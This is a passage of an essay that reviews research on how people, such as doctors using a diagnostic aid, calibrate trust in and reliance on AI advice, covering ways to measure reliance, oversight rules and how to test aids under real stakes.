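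Calibration matters when a mistaken estimate of the aid's accuracy changes whether someone checks it. A doctor who thinks the aid is right on 98% of urgent cases is slightly overconfident but still checks. One who thinks it is right on 99.5% stops checking, and the average loss rises from 10 to 30. On routine cases, a doctor who thinks the aid is right only 90% of the time checks every scan, and so accepts a loss of 2 to avoid a loss of 1.2.

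An overall accuracy figure can mislead even a careful doctor. If an aid were right on 99% of 900 routine cases but only 79% of 100 urgent ones, its overall accuracy would still be 97%. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, finds the same idea in American legal ethics. Under a 2024 American Bar Association opinion, how much lawyers must verify AI output depends on the tool and the task, and they may check less when earlier testing gives good grounds for it. Williams points out that the duty concerns verification rather than trust because the law does not regulate attitudes, only conduct.

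Some people already seem to combine trust with checking. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students. About two-thirds agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it, and agreement had no detectable correlation with trust (r = .01, 95% confidence interval −.15 to .17). Respondents were more likely to say they always verified facts (68%) than creative ideas (37%). But the survey measured trust and checking with one statement each, and people may overstate how often they check. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation became −.12, so a modest link remains possible.

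### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Appropriate reliance usually means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. Sixteen reported how accurate people's final decisions were, eight how often people agreed with the AI, and eight how often they switched to its answer. None of these figures shows whether people could tell good advice from bad. For example, a doctor who blindly followed the aid in the clinic would be 97% accurate without judging any of its advice.

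Better measures require people to answer once before they see the advice and again afterwards. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both rates exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because a correct final answer in those cases may only mean that they happened to think alike.

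Shaw and Nave counted right and wrong advice separately in their opening experiment, though they did not collect participants' first answers. The 238 people with access to an AI assistant consulted it on about half of the reasoning puzzles. They then followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They had some ability to spot errors but rejected only about one wrong answer in five.

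Separate counts matter even more when the stakes change. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions and the aid contradicts the first answer every time, rightly in 80 cases and wrongly in 20. These invented figures show two ways in which higher stakes could reduce reliance by the same amount:

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
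| Low stakes | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 88% | 76 |
| High stakes, more caution | 54 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 64% | 64 |
| High stakes, better judgement | 62 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 64% | 80 |

A researcher who recorded only the fall from 88% to 64% could not tell whether danger had improved people's decisions or made them worse. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the two. It measures sensitivity, or how well someone tells right advice from wrong, as

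d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed)

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. In the three rows, d′ is 0.44, 0.45 and 2.04. The cautious person is no better at spotting errors than before and simply rejects more of everything.

*Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al.) applied this approach to bets that people made with AI recommendations. A more reliable AI raised accuracy and sensitivity but did not change response bias, the general tendency to favor one response. Participants undervalued the recommendations, which helped mainly by showing them when not to bet.

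The two rates have their own weakness, because sensible reliance lets some errors through. Doctors who leave routine scans unchecked accept every mistake the aid makes on them, so they score zero for rejecting wrong advice, even though the errors caught would not justify the effort of checking. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) addresses this by counting people as over-relying only if they follow the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would.

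The framework also distinguishes the loss caused by relying too much or too little from the loss caused by misjudging individual cases. If the cautious person in the table had chosen perfectly which 64 pieces of advice to follow, they would have had 84 right answers. Assuming that perfect choice was possible, they lost 16 right answers by relying too little and another 20 by following the wrong advice.

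### When trust ratings and behaviour disagree

Surveys of trust are much cheaper than any of these measures, but their results can differ from what people do. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI decision support under risk or conflicting information and concluded that when reported trust falls, reliance does not consistently fall by as much. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, for example, people trusted an AI system somewhat less after it made errors but continued to over-rely on it.

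The conclusion is plausible, but only two of the six studies measured how behaviour changed. Only one of those, Fahnenstich and colleagues' comparison of human and AI advice, varied risk. None of the six formally tested whether reliance rose and fell with the AI's performance.

Reliance can also change when trust does not. On the virtual mast, people with a full diagnosis checked more at 70 metres although average trust had not changed. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a similar mismatch when they varied the aid's reliability instead of the danger. Eighty people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange squares, and could change their answer after seeing the aid's answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over the session for half of them and fell from 100% to 50% for the other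 half.

Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. But when people disagreed with the aid, they switched to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The difference between the two trends was significant (p < .001), though neither trend was significant on its own.

People may have done this without noticing any change in the aid. A very reliable aid contradicts people mainly when they are wrong, and they may already have felt unsure about those images. They would then switch more often even if their opinion of the aid stayed the same. Holland and colleagues counted all switches together, so we can't tell from their measure whether people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

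The pattern that Fike and colleagues describe is the more dangerous one for a clinic. If doctors report less trust after a serious error, managers may assume the doctors have become more careful, even though they are accepting as many wrong answers as before.

### Requiring checks where errors are catastrophic

The cost model supports compulsory checks on urgent cases if the checks catch enough errors. A check that costs 10 and catches a share *q* of errors saves 30*q* on average, so it is worth doing only if it catches more than a third of them, but few organisations know what share their checks catch.

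Raees and Papangelis list methods that improved appropriate reliance in experiments, including second opinions and "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. Several kinds of explanation, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, had no effect. Most of these findings come from one or two experiments each, so they are a better reason to test a method than to require it.

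In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations of an AI's advice reduced over-reliance in easy decisions but not in hard ones. Compulsory checks may fail on hard decisions for the same reason, since a doctor who can't read a scan without help can't do much to verify the aid's reading of it. Asking a specialist who has not seen the aid's answer would be a better check, though a more expensive one.

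Williams also objects to rules that simply demand careful review. A lawyer can look up every case an AI system cites, but can find one it left out only by redoing the research. In 2026, New York's court system adopted a policy with a model rule under which people who sign a filing certify that they have reviewed any AI-assisted text. Williams argues that such procedures take the place of evidence about how often the tools fail and how often reviewers notice. The Berlin experiment also gives reason to doubt these rules, because participants skipped checks they had been told always to make.

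The European Union's AI Act also relies on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, and can disregard or override that output. This duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These products include medical devices, which generally count as high-risk, according to the Austrian AI project ALAIT (2024). The Act does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

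### Telling people the stakes, and reminding them

The clinic's doctors can apply different thresholds only if they know which cases are urgent. The aid could show beside each answer what an error would mean for that patient. The best support for this is the film-question experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which people asked for less AI advice and gave more right answers when mistakes cost them money. But the advice was nearly always wrong, so the experiments can't show whether people would have rejected good advice too.

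Putting money at stake also had little effect on people's confidence. In the one experiment with stakes that measured confidence, when nothing was at stake, people without AI advice rated theirs at about 30 out of 100, and people with advice rated theirs at about 76. With money at stake, those with AI advice still averaged 73.5, although only 17% of their answers were right. People who feel that sure have little reason to check, even when a decision is labeled high-stakes.

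Feedback may help more than stakes alone. Wharton Executive Education reports that people in Shaw and Nave's experiments were far more likely to override wrong advice when they earned money for accuracy and learned at once whether each answer was right. The experiment combined the two, so we can't tell how much each contributed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) treats over-reliance as partly a problem of incentives and tests a model of it in an experiment. Clinics can rarely give immediate feedback, because learning whether a diagnosis was right may take months.

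Reminders also have to counter people's tendency to get used to danger, since their sense of danger on the virtual mast faded within one session. The clinic's aid would make errors too rarely to keep doctors alert. A doctor who sees 20 urgent cases a month would meet an error about once every seven weeks, and might not recognise it.

The clinic could add test cases with known errors, and reveal them before they affected anyone's treatment. This would give doctors feedback and measure how many errors they catch. A confident estimate would take a lot of test cases, because a doctor who caught all 20 errors in a test could still be missing as many as 14% in the long run. I know of no experiment that has followed people for long enough to show whether such tests keep them careful.

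### The risk of rejecting good advice

Warnings about risk may make people reject advice that would have helped them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) offers some evidence for this. In its experiment, 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. Researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

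A warning that leads doctors to ignore an aid they had been following unchecked could more than triple the average loss. Suppose a doctor working alone would be right about 90% of urgent cases. With the same invented loss values as before, the average loss is 30 if the doctor follows the aid unchecked, 10 if they check its answer, and 100 if they ignore it.

A warning can prompt doctors to check the aid's advice instead of casting doubt on the aid. A good check won't lead them to reject correct advice, so the only drawback is the time it takes. The warning still reduces the average loss if fewer than about 22% of doctors respond by ignoring the aid and the rest check its advice. A notice reading "compare this with the previous scan", with that scan one click away, should therefore work better than one reading "AI can make mistakes".

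How much it helps to check an aid's answer depends on the quality of the check. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative, and a citation can do either. In one study, doctors found a language model's wrong answers much more persuasive when they thought a citation supported those answers.

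### Testing with real consequences

Organisations often choose an aid based on surveys or trials in which participants had nothing to lose. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or online workers, and that nearly half set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Fike and colleagues report that most of the experiments in their review described a risk to participants rather than exposing them to one. Results from such tests may not apply to a doctor who is accountable for the decision.

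For the same reason, a bank could not safely conclude that customers would treat advice about a large investment like advice about a small one just because Kapadia and colleagues did not detect an effect of stakes.

A hospital could have its own doctors work through past cases with known outcomes, under normal time pressure and with a real consequence for accuracy, such as a bonus or a review by colleagues. It would record what they checked and what they decided, and tally the results separately for right and wrong advice from the aid, in both routine and urgent cases.

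Such a test has to be large. If doctors catch 90% of the aid's errors on urgent cases but only 80% on routine ones, the hospital would need about 200 wrong answers on each kind of case to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if each doctor judged many cases. An aid that is right 97% of the time would make that many errors in about 6,700 cases of each kind. The hospital could reduce this to 800 of each kind by selecting cases so that a quarter of the aid's answers were wrong. But seeing that many errors might make doctors more suspicious of the aid than they are at work, and the test would then overstate how many errors they normally catch.
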